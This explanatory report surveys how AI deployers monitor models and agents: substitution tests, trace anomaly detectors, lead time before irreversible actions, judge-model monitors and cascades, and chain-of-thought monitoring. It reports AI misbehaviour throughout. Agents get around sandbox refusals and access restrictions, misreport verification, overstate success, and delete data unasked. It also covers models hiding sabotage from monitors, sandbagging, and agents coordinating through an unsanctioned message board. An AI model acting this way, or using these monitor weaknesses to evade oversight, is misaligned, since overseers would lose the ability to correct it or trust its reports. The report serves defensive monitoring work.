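A dishonest provider could recognise test prompts and send them to the genuine model if the prompts look unusual. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) make the prompts harder to recognise by sending the provider ordinary questions, each only once. They run each question many times on their own copy of the genuine model (typically 100, according to *DiFR*, 2025) and rank the provider's answer among the results. If the models match, the ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest. Zhu and colleagues report that their test detected more substitutions than Gao's for the same number of queries, including when the provider swapped the model for only some requests.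 The auditor has to be able to run the genuine model, so the test doesn't work for closed models such as Claude.

The cheapest method uses a model's next-token probabilities. Some interfaces return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token and compare the average log-probabilities from two periods. Averaging is necessary because the values vary slightly even when the model stays the same.

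*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the output token. It searches for "border inputs", prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely. The model sometimes outputs one token and sometimes the other, and a tiny change to the model can make it always output the same one. Each test sends five of these prompts, three times each.

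The table compares how well tests detect small, deliberate changes to open models. AUC is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | What the interface must return | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly queries at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.88 | $332 |
| Gao's comparison of answers | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
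| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | One token | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The border-input figures come from the 2026 paper, which used more models and a wider range of changes, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. In that paper, an adapted version of Gao's test reached 0.88 for $67 a year. The team that developed the two cheap methods also built the benchmark. At these costs, the methods also differ in speed. The costs for the first three cover one answer to each prompt per hour, but each test in the experiment used ten answers per prompt, which would take ten hours to collect. The $2.20 pays for a complete border-input test every hour.

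On live services, log-probability tracking flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints in just over four months. Nobody could check most of them. Two providers declined to give details and two didn't reply. The method compares the latest 24 hourly samples with the 24 before them, so a change may take up to a day to show its full effect. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

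The border-input team checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a provider's public changelog, which showed that requests for a small Mistral model now went to a different model twice its size. The team counted a change only if it lasted at least four days, so confirming one took at least that long. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, 78% had at least one usable border input.

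Faults that affect few requests can escape these tests. When Anthropic's routing bug sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, 15 randomly routed queries would have had an 11% chance of reaching one of those servers in any given hour. Even then, the test would probably have missed one abnormal answer among 14 normal ones. The tests also can't detect misbehaviour by an unchanged model, and the model behind the refund agent that IBM found may not have changed.

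A test that reacts to one step of extra training will also react to many harmless updates, so its alarm is weak grounds for a halt but a good reason to judge more outputs for a while. If the service with 10,000 answers a day raised the share it judges from 1% to 100% after each alarm, it could detect a doubled failure rate in 8.5 hours instead of 35 days.

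## Anomaly detection on agent traces

The tests described so far need many outputs, and most need someone to grade each one. An anomaly detector can work within a single run and needs no grades. It compares each step with a record of healthy runs and raises an alarm when the difference grows too large. This can take less than a thousandth of a second per step, so an operator can check every step an agent takes. It is harder to raise correct alarms early enough to stop an irreversible action.

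### From a trace to an alarm

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, describes a detector that works as follows:

1. Extract features. The detector turns each step into 43 numbers. Thirty-two represent the step's text (an embedding, in which similar texts get similar numbers), four describe how unsure the model was of its tokens, and seven describe the action, such as its type, how long it took and whether it returned an error. A deployer could add the tool's arguments or the cost of the step.
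2. Learn a baseline. A small neural network trains on healthy runs only and learns to predict the next step's numbers.
3. Score the surprise. This is the largest gap between a predicted and an actual number, scaled by the usual size of that gap in healthy runs and then squared.
4. Add up the surprise with CUSUM, the running score from the previous section. Each step adds its standardised surprise minus κ, a fixed allowance that lets ordinary surprise fade away.
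5. Set a threshold. If the operator accepts false alarms in 5% of healthy runs, the threshold is the score that 95% of held-back healthy runs never exceed. The alarm goes off at the first step above it.

The detector keeps separate scores for text, uncertainty and actions, and uses the highest. If it averaged all 43 numbers instead, a change in the four uncertainty numbers could go undetected. Scoring a step takes about 0.2 milliseconds, and extracting its features typically takes another 0.7.

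### Rules, novelty scores and sequence models

Fixed rules can detect some misbehaviour without a baseline. A rule can raise an alarm when an agent repeats the same call, contacts a forbidden destination or retries an action after a denial. Rules are easy to explain and can trigger on the first offence, but they catch only behaviour that someone anticipated and prohibited.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tests a rule that measures how much a coding agent cycles through the same states. A strict threshold gave no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failed runs. A looser one caught 85.2%, but about one in seven of its alarms was false. The paper recommends strict thresholds for automatic resets and looser ones for alerting a person.

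Software can also learn rules from past failures. In *AgentGuard* (2026), reviewers examined 300 runs of a coding agent with 15 learned rules. They found 129 safety gains and 32 adverse effects, mostly the loss of legitimate work.

A novelty score measures how far a step or run lies from healthy ones. A common version, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much each feature normally varies and which features vary together. Each score is calculated without reference to earlier ones, so the method suits sudden changes in short runs. *Skynet* (2026) applies the idea to whole workflows. It caught every anomaly on two benchmarks, with false alarms on 0.89% of healthy runs. At that rate, a deployer with 10,000 healthy runs a day would get 89 false alarms a day.

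Sequence models, such as Dubey's predictor, use the order of steps. They can detect a pattern that builds up gradually, but they need time to do so. The predictor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher than the novelty score's for failures that lasted at most three steps after onset, and 40 points higher for those that lasted nine or more.

| Detector | Tends to catch | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
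| Fixed rule | Loops, forbidden destinations, retries after a denial | Anything without a rule |
| Novelty score | Sudden, unusual steps | Wrong actions that look ordinary |
| Sequence model | Patterns that build up over several steps | Short failures and very slow drift |

Combining detectors helps, but still misses many failures. Dubey deliberately introduced 1,002 failures and tested a sequence model and a novelty score on them. Both detectors caught 372, only the sequence model caught 273, only the novelty score caught 57, and neither caught 300.

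### Detection by type of failure

Dubey's data include 2,823 agent runs, many with deliberately introduced faults. The table shows how often the main detector caught each kind of fault across nine sets of real agent runs, some of which lacked certain kinds.

| Fault | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48–100% |
| Chain of tool errors | 17–100%; at least 55% in seven of nine sets |
| Change of goal | 66–86% in four of five sets |
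| Malformed tool results | 5–50% |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0–20% |

The detector did well when the agent's behaviour changed and badly when only the content was wrong. Adding nine features based on the content of tool results raised detection of corrupted content from about 28% to 59%. A wrong but plausible number still looks normal, so detecting it requires an outside reference.

Results were weaker on other researchers' data. On AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent failures, the detector caught 4.8% of failed runs at a threshold meant to give false alarms in 5% of healthy runs, so an alarm was almost no evidence of failure. The detector had few steps to analyse, since 61% of the failures ended within three steps of onset.

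Yet the same detector ranked failed runs above healthy ones fairly well on that data, with an AUC of 0.745, where 0.5 is chance. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) explains that AUC averages over many thresholds that an operator would never use. In a more extreme example from *PrefixGuard* (2026), 25 of the 48 trained monitors, given a 10% false-alarm limit, never raised an alert on any test run. On that paper's most successful benchmark, a monitor caught 83.7% of failures with 8.8% false alarms. An operator should therefore ask for the detection rate at a false-alarm rate it can tolerate.

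Dubey also planned a study of fabrication, in which an agent invents a result. The preregistered plan required at least ten cases, but only two appeared in 55 runs. There were nine cases across all 175 runs without introduced faults, and the agent had invented an input in only two of them. Dubey therefore makes no claim about how well the detector catches fabrication.

Simple checks worked better for some faults. One program recalculated an agent's reported total from its tool results, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The anomaly detector caught 54% of the same failures and raised false alarms in 17% of healthy runs. Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting those failures, but they also caught 93% of failures in 120 later runs, again with no false alarms. The checks suit tasks in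 which someone can list the required calls and recalculate the answer, which excludes much open-ended work.

### Repair by rollback

When a check failed, Dubey returned the agent to its last fact-gathering step and ran it again from there. Rerunning without feedback recovered 16% of 55 wrong runs. Telling the agent which check had failed, without giving the correct value, recovered 45%. Across all 120 runs, this feedback raised task success from 52% to 73% and added about one model call per run, without making any correct run wrong. Supplying the correct values as well recovered only 36%, so the benefit didn't come from giving the agent the answer.

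The rollback rebuilds only the conversation, so it works if the agent has just calculated a wrong total, but it wouldn't reverse a payment. Repeating a step doesn't help when a tool is broken, because the agent gets the same bad result again. In those cases the useful response was to stop, and Dubey's system ended looping runs after 10 steps instead of 30.

These results come from one preprint. The agents used small open models and one commercial model on research tasks and tasks with simulated tools, so the recovery rate might not carry over to more capable agents.

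### Where faults enter, and what happens to the evidence

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 published failures from six multi-agent systems back to the earliest fault that led to each. In the 88 runs from the Who&When collection, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 5.5 steps later. Most faults were wrong decisions or fabrications.

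In 68 of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure. Agents acted on this evidence in seven runs. In 41 runs an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. One agent assigned to verify results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). No response removed the fault completely, although four removed part of it. The agents typically chose a different next action but kept the false belief, so the problem returned.

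This is partly because the study sampled only failed runs, and a run in which agents repaired every fault would have succeeded. The study therefore can't show how often detection leads to a successful repair. It also tested the systems' own checks, not a dedicated anomaly detector.

Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would repeat the fault. This fits Dubey's result that a rollback worked much better when the agent also learned which check had failed.

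Claude, a language model, did the annotation, and the study does not measure how well it agrees with human annotators. The tasks were mostly questions and programming in isolated environments, and in 92 runs no action affected a shared or outside system. The study shows where errors enter such tasks but provides almost no evidence about irreversible harm.

### Can a program find the faulty step?

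Finding the faulty step shortens an investigation and shows an operator how far to roll back. It usually happens after the run, so it does little to speed up detection. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) accordingly treats anomaly detection and failure diagnosis as separate tasks.

The usual benchmark is Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which people labelled the agent responsible and the decisive step. Naming the agent is easier because a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out. According to Dubey, early methods reached 53.5% accuracy for the agent but only 14.2% for the step.

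Scores for identifying the exact step have since risen. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on the 126 shorter, algorithm-generated runs. *FALAT* (2026) presents a method that follows dependencies between steps and also gives results for the longer, hand-crafted runs.

| Method | Algorithm-generated runs | Hand-crafted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.9% | Not reported |
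| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.2% | Not reported |
| FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, repeated tests | 45.2–50.0% | Not reported |

The test set-ups differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. Current models still miss the labelled step in at least half of these short runs.

The labels are also imperfect targets. Wang and colleagues found a fault before the labelled step in 37 of 88 runs. They also found that 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs ended when a model provider's content filter crashed the system. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written, and most of the labels for these runs attributed the fault to an agent.

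A larger successor, Who&When Pro, includes deliberately introduced errors. *BLADE* (2026) removes information that would reveal the location of those errors from the dataset's files, and scores from tests that left it in could be too high. *DeFA* (2026) also counts answers within one or three steps of the label as correct. That is accurate enough for an engineer reading the trace, but an automatic rollback that stops one step too late keeps the fault.

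### Lead time before an irreversible action

For a halt, the measure that matters is lead time: the steps or seconds between the first alarm and the first irreversible harmful action. If the alarm comes at time A and the action at time I, then

lead time = I − A.

A halt prevents the action only if it takes effect within the lead time, which must also cover any wait for a person to read the alert. If the lead time is negative, even an instant halt can't prevent the action.

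*POLAR* (2026) gives payments, bookings and changes to customer records as examples of actions that can be irreversible. An undo window, such as Railway's 48 hours for deletions, increases the lead time by delaying the point at which the action becomes irreversible.

*Bistable by Construction* (2026) measured a median gap of 1.53 seconds between an agent's actions in five debugging runs. At that pace, a warning ten steps ahead leaves about 15 seconds, which is enough time for an automatic halt but not for an engineer to read a ticket.

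Several studies report lead time or something close to it:

- Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, report that their sequence model intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long runs. It checks each action before the agent executes it and takes 25 milliseconds per call, so a lead of a single step is enough.
- Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found a median of twelve steps left in the run when the alarm fired, with about 1% false alarms on runs the attack had not touched. The harm in their test came only after the run, and alarms came later when they removed obvious clues.
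- *ProbGuard* (2025) gives lead times in seconds for simulated driving, with warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation at a setting with no false alarms. This is a maximum, so a typical warning could be much shorter.

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor with rewards that depend on when it stops the agent. It labels the first step at which a risk is visible, the step that breaks the policy and the last step at which stopping still prevents harm. Before the risk is visible, the monitor earns a reward only for letting the agent continue. At the last step where stopping prevents harm, it earns one only for stopping the agent. The paper's main score combines detection with false alarms and doesn't measure how much time remained to prevent harm after detection.

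Other studies use "early" differently. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) measures lead time to the onset of a failure within a single answer. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), which monitors robots, counts an alarm as early if it comes before the shortest successful run would have finished, even if the failure is already beyond recovery.

Measuring progress as a share of the run can also mislead. Zhao and colleagues tested detectors on the first quarter of coding runs, and a model using only the size of the run reached an AUC of 0.79. But the size of the first quarter reveals the length of the whole run, which a live monitor doesn't know. On the customer-service benchmark tau-bench, no detector reached their target of 0.70 at any point, even with the complete trace.

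### An accurate alarm that comes too late

Suppose an agent pays suppliers. At step 7 of a 40-step run, it copies an account number from an old invoice. At step 19 it sends the payment, which the bank can't recall. The payment then fails to match the ledger, and from step 22 the agent repeats the same check. A loop detector that requires five repeated steps raises an alarm at step 26.

The detector's lead time is minus seven steps, which means it flagged the run about 11 seconds too late at 1.53 seconds per action. This would still look like a success on a benchmark, because the run did fail and the detector flagged it with 35% of the steps remaining.

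Suppose that 100 runs each send one wrong payment. The loop detector flags 95 of them but only 20 before the payment, so a halt can prevent at most 20 losses. A simpler check compares the account number with the supplier's record just before each payment. It flags only 50 of the errors, but a halt can prevent all 50 of those losses.

Late alarms also occur in real tests. *BAGEN* (2026) asked models during a task whether they could finish within their budget. In runs that eventually failed, the models still answered yes more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and the rate fell sharply only in the last fifth. *RESCUE* (2026) examines a robot monitor that caught 87.9% of failures, on average at step 133 of 220. Because so little time was left to save, resetting the robot after each alarm was worthwhile only if fewer than about 1% of successful runs triggered a false alarm, but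 7.25% did.

A weak alarm can be more useful if it triggers a narrower response than a halt. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents that wrongly accepted an accusation of error and then damaged correct work. A gate on every destructive action reduced this damage by about 72%. A gate that activated only when the recent trace looked suspicious reduced it by about 74%, and wouldn't need to interrupt the agent at other times.

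### What a healthy baseline cannot show

An anomaly detector can flag a task just because it is new, and it can miss harmful behaviour that looks ordinary. The refund agent that IBM found issued bad refunds by using the normal tool in the normal way. If those refunds had begun before the deployer collected the baseline, the detector would have treated them as normal.

The baseline also depends on the model. Dubey trained a detector on runs of one model and applied it to another model doing the same tasks. The detector raised alarms in 75% of healthy runs and was no better than chance at ranking failures above healthy runs. After recalibration on the second model, its AUC rose to 0.885. An operator may therefore need to collect new healthy runs after each model update, and would lack reliable detection just when a new fault is most likely. Letting the detector keep learning avoids this gap,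 but it could gradually learn to classify misbehaviour as normal.

Slow deviations can stay below any threshold. The CUSUM score never rises if the surprise at each step stays below the allowance κ. Dubey found that slow changes in an agent's goal evaded every detector that scored surprise step by step. An attacker can exploit this. *ConfGuard* (2026) protects agents that schedule machine maintenance. An attacker who kept each change to the sensor readings within the permitted range still caused false maintenance alarms in 64% of healthy cases.

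Coordination between agents may not be visible in any single run. An agent that leaves a note in a shared file looks normal, and so does one that reads it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to exchange messages between runs that were supposed to be isolated. To detect this, an operator has to compare runs, for example by counting how many write to the same unexpected location. That requires a common log and a baseline for the whole group of agents, including the files and messages they legitimately share.

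## Models that monitor other models

A judge model can compare each refund with the policy, so it is more likely than an anomaly detector to catch the refund agent that IBM found. But judge models cost more and take longer, so an operator has to choose which runs to judge and whether the agent should wait for the verdict.

### How a judge model reads a trace

To check the hypothetical refund agent, a deployer could give a judge model the trace of one run, along with a prompt that contains the refund policy, the kinds of misbehaviour to look for and a severity scale. The judge returns a category, a severity and perhaps a short explanation. A program files the mild cases and sends the serious ones to a person who can withdraw the refund tool.

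A monitoring model can use only the information the deployer gives it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's most capable released model, compares three kinds of monitor. A reasoning-only monitor reads the inputs and the text the monitored model writes for itself before it acts. An action-only monitor reads the inputs, outputs, tool calls and results. A full-context monitor reads all of these, and OpenAI uses this kind in production.

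More context can improve detection. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers that Anthropic uses to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the older system, one classifier read the request and another read only the answer. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. When a single classifier read the request and answer together, they found two in 226,000 attempts, about half the rate, though two is too few for a precise comparison. The single classifier cost 50% more to run.

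OpenAI's monitor rates each case's severity from 0 to 4. The table shows results from a simulation in which Astra redid the final turn of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff.

| Severity | Meaning | Share of Astra's runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Milder misbehaviour, such as overstating success | 13.62% |
| 3 | An action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking | 0.063% |
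| 4 | An action that is part of a broader misaligned plan | None |

At these rates, a service with 10,000 runs a day would get about 1,360 mild flags and six serious ones. A small team could read six long traces carefully but not 1,360, so the severity score largely determines how long a case waits. OpenAI's production system pages the security team only for the highest-priority cases. If the monitor flags a serious action but ranks it too low, the case may sit in a queue, like the ticket that nobody read for 20 hours in the refund example.

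### Checking before or after the action

An inline monitor can stop a harmful action, but it delays every action it checks. Monitoring after the fact avoids this delay but can prevent only later harm.

| | Inline | After the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Delay added | One verdict for each checked step | None |
| Compute cost | One verdict per checked step, sometimes with a rereading of the run so far | As little as one reading of the finished run |
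| Harm it can prevent | The checked action and everything after it | Later actions, or only later runs if it waits for the run to end |
| Effect of a false alarm | Interrupts good work | Takes up a reviewer's time |

If an agent makes 40 tool calls and a judge takes three seconds to check each one, checking them all adds two minutes to the run, while checking only the two calls that move money adds six seconds. Small classifiers are much faster. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, estimate that a small safety model could return a verdict within a millisecond on a chip their company has designed but not yet manufactured. They estimate that this is 38 to 39 times faster than on a current NVIDIA data-centre chip, which implies a delay of up to about 40 milliseconds today.

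The compute needed can grow faster than the delay. If the judge rereads the whole run at each of 40 equal steps, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 steps' worth of text, about 20 times as much as if it read the run once at the end. Caching, which stores the judge's work on earlier text, avoids most of this repetition. According to Cunningham and colleagues, caching makes it practical to check an answer continuously while the model writes it.

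Codex has an inline monitor called Auto-review. Before the agent runs certain commands outside its sandbox (a restricted workspace), a second model checks them, blocks any it judges unsafe and tells the agent not to try anything similar. In OpenAI's tests of what agents do after such a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying similar commands. Astra, a later model, never did so in the tests. Because an agent may keep trying, a deployer also needs a rule for repeated refusals, such as ending the run after the second refusal.

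Inline checks are worth the delay when harm is sudden, as when PocketOS's database was deleted. For slower harm, a judge model that reviews runs afterwards may be enough. The hypothetical refund agent misbehaved for 50 hours. Having a judge review each run within an hour, and a rule that then disabled the refund tool, would have prevented about 98% of the harm without making customers wait.

### Cascades

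Operators can reduce costs by having a cheap classifier read everything and pass only suspicious cases to a more expensive judge. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the approach to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little computation rejected the vast majority of negative examples.

The cost per exchange is

c₁ + e × c₂,

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap classifier, c₂ is the cost of the expensive judge and e is the share of traffic that the classifier escalates to the judge.

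Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day and the judge costs a tenth of a cent per exchange, so judging everything costs $1,000 a day. If a classifier that costs a third as much screens every exchange and escalates 10% to the judge, the daily total is $333 + $100 = $433. The classifier accounts for 77% of this, so making it cheaper would save more than escalating fewer exchanges. If the classifier cost almost nothing and escalated 5.5% of exchanges, the total would fall to about $55.

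The proportions in this example come from two of Anthropic's systems. In the one that uses less compute, the first stage is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the numbers the guarded model already produces internally as it writes. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word doesn't trigger it. A probe needs access to the model's internals, so a deployer that rents a closed model can't build one.

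The judge never reads the harmful exchanges that the first stage fails to escalate. Suppose 100 of the million exchanges are harmful, the first stage escalates 95 of them, and the judge catches 90% of those it reads. The cascade then catches about 86, compared with 90 if the judge had read everything. Operators can limit this loss by setting the first stage to escalate more readily, even if it then escalates many harmless exchanges, because a wrong escalation costs only a tenth of a cent, while a wrong refusal denies a user an answer.

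The table compares the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, with the older system's compute cost set to 100.

| System | Relative compute cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 test attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then a combined score from probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 |

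Part of the drop from 150 to 27.8 came from a newer, more efficient classifier, not the cascade. The result in the last row is based on a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, so its lead over the other cascade is uncertain.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2025 version increased compute by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The 2026 version adds about 1% to compute when it guards Claude Opus 4.0, and it refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month-long trial. At a million harmless requests a day, those rates would mean 3,800 additional wrong refusals with the 2025 version and 500 wrong refusals in total with the 2026 version.

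The 1% figure may not apply to monitoring agents, because these classifiers look for one kind of misuse, while a judge of agents may have to reason about long traces and many kinds of misbehaviour. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) calculated overhead by counting the tokens that each classifier would read and write on 1,000 real exchanges. Classifiers that reason before giving a verdict write more tokens, which increases this overhead. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring all of Astra's tool use by outside customers comes at "significant compute cost", but gives no figure.

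### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described using GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor the coding agents that its own staff use. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that the monitor had run for five months and read tens of millions of traces, including the agents' reasoning. Less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored.

About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's tests. No real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, and found others that would probably have gone unnoticed.

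The monitor reviewed each session within 30 minutes after it ended. If an agent misbehaved ten minutes into a four-hour session, the alert could come 4 hours and 20 minutes later, and someone would still have to read it. OpenAI hopes reviews will eventually be fast enough to check actions before they take effect. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's monitoring has covered all internal tool use by Astra and can page people who are able to stop the work.

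Reviewing a session after it ends can still prevent harm in later ones. In one case, an agent ran into an access restriction and tried several ways around it before complying. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and changed them, which made similar incidents less frequent but didn't eliminate them.

These figures don't show how much the monitor missed. According to Tarre, OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet measure this confidently on real traffic. The match with employees' reports covers only misbehaviour that employees notice. If they had reported 30 cases and the monitor had flagged them all, OpenAI could be 95% confident that the monitor catches at least 90% of similar cases. That would be little evidence that it catches hidden sabotage, which employees would probably miss. Finding no top-severity cases is also weak evidence that none occurred, unless the monitor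 would have recognised one. The monitor performed perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI says the test was easier than real use in several respects.

When an OpenAI researcher announced the monitor on a public forum, one reader asked why a scheming model would report itself, since OpenAI was using its latest model to monitor that same model. The researcher agreed that OpenAI needed to watch for collusion and measure it, but thought its most powerful models were the best monitors for now. The researcher added that several monitors, including older models, read each trace, and that most of the misbehaviour so far had come from agents trying too hard to complete their tasks.

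Another reader called employees' reports a low standard and asked how OpenAI tested the monitor against deliberate evasion. The researcher replied that the model would first have to plan the evasion, and that the monitor would probably detect the plan because current models seemed unable to control their reasoning. OpenAI also considered testing the monitor against deliberate attacks a high priority.

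A third objection was that publishing what the monitor covers could help a future model evade it. The researcher thought making such monitoring normal across the industry was more important, because other companies appeared to be doing less of it.

### Reasoning as an early signal

A monitor can raise an alarm before a model's first harmful action if it reads the model's reasoning, or chain of thought, as the model writes it.

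Reasoning can also reveal motives. A refund outside policy could be an honest mistake, but not if the agent wrote in its reasoning that the refund breaks the policy and will earn a good review. A model that deliberately does badly in a test can look the same as one that lacks the skill if the monitor sees only their actions.

In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read a model's reasoning performed substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions, and they generally did better when the reasoning was longer. The tests measured whether a monitor judged a run correctly, not how early, so they don't show how much sooner a monitor catches misbehaviour when it can read the reasoning. A monitor that runs only after a session ends can't prevent anything in that session, even if it reads the reasoning.

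In September 2026, OpenAI said that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Even in tests that did not encourage evasion, Astra often wrote shorter reasoning, or almost none, and left out evidence that a monitor needed. In several tests, the gap largely closed when Astra wrote as much reasoning as Sol. Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but monitors that saw the full context generally did worse.

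Astra is also much better than Sol at controlling its reasoning, which weakens the answer the researcher gave about evasion six months earlier. When OpenAI told the models what to write in their reasoning or how to write it, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Astra sometimes avoided the highest-priority alert when OpenAI told it to hide simulated sabotage. A more sensitive full-context monitor missed almost none of this sabotage, but OpenAI designed it with little concern for false alarms. OpenAI also concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra secretly trying to do badly in tests.

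OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal complex reasoning within unrelated text. When Astra secretly solved difficult maths problems during coding tasks, a full-context monitor that was looking for such work detected it every time.

The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that Astra, without writing any reasoning, can solve about half of maths problems that take people 31 minutes. Sol reaches that rate only on problems that take people under 4 minutes. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. It also found that up to 80% of customer-facing reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. A deployer whose monitor relies on those summaries would then have to judge most steps from actions alone.

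OpenAI released Astra partly because it broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol in tests. The company relies mainly on the model's training to prevent misbehaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer. In the simulation of coding tasks, the monitor flagged Astra 34 times at severity 3 or above and Sol 73 times. But the monitor based its judgements on the models' reasoning, so some of the difference could be because Astra's reasoning revealed less.

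Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues that this kind of monitoring will very probably no longer work in a year.

OpenAI's Astra uses looped transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers several times so the model can do more computation before it writes a token. Some outside experts were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026). They feared that other companies would extend the technique until humans could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all. OpenAI is fairly confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning,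 but it is still investigating the cause. OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit, which the system card does not specify, without new ways to show that its models are aligned.

An operator can measure how much its monitor depends on the monitored model's written reasoning by running the monitor on traces of known misbehaviour, once with the reasoning and once without. If it catches 90% of them with the reasoning but only 40% without, detection could fall toward 40% when a new model writes less reasoning.

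### Shared blind spots and monitor drift

A judge can miss an agent's mistake without colluding with it, because it can make the same mistake. Suppose a refund policy allows returns "within 30 days", meaning 30 days from the order. An agent and a judge built on the same model might both count from delivery, so the judge would approve the agent's late refunds. A judge built on a different model might interpret the rule differently, and the disagreement could send the case to a person.

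If two monitors each miss 20% of bad runs and their misses are independent, only 4% of bad runs get past both, but if they miss the same runs, the second monitor adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The study did not compare the monitors with the model they guarded, so it is only indirect evidence that a monitor shares the blind spots of a similar model.

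A smaller or cheaper judge may have the same faults as the model it monitors because, as a reader pointed out in the forum discussion, companies train small models on the outputs of larger ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a 2023 proposal by Greenblatt and others that combines a weaker but trusted model, a stronger untrusted one and limited human review. The combination performed much better than any of the three alone.

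A monitor can also become less accurate when the model it watches changes. In one of OpenAI's coding tests, the monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol even when their reasoning was similarly short. The main cause was where the monitor drew the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, but Astra also described forbidden workarounds in slightly milder terms.

Changing the monitor can make its results hard to compare over time. OpenAI expanded the misbehaviour categories it tracks from 6 to 11, so a later rise in flags could come from the added categories. Before switching monitors, an operator can run the old and new versions on the same human-labelled traces. If the old version flags 90 of 100 bad runs and the new one flags 80, the operator should expect fewer flags on bad runs even if the agent's behaviour stays the same.

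## Reports from users and outsiders

Customers, employees and strangers sometimes report faults that every monitor missed, because they aren't limited to the kinds of misbehaviour listed in a judge model's prompt. But a report arrives only if somebody notices the fault, objects to it and knows where to complain.

### From a complaint to someone who can halt

| Channel | What it offers | What it tends to miss |
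|---|---|---|
| Rating buttons | Large numbers, each linked to one answer | Faults that users like |
| Support tickets | A description, often with an account and a time | Faults too small to be worth a ticket |
| Employee channels | Traces, and reporters who know whom to call | Uses that employees never make of the product |
| Public posts | Faults that many people share | The version and time needed to find the trace |
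| Researchers' flaw reports | Steps that reproduce the fault | Ordinary faults that interest no researcher |
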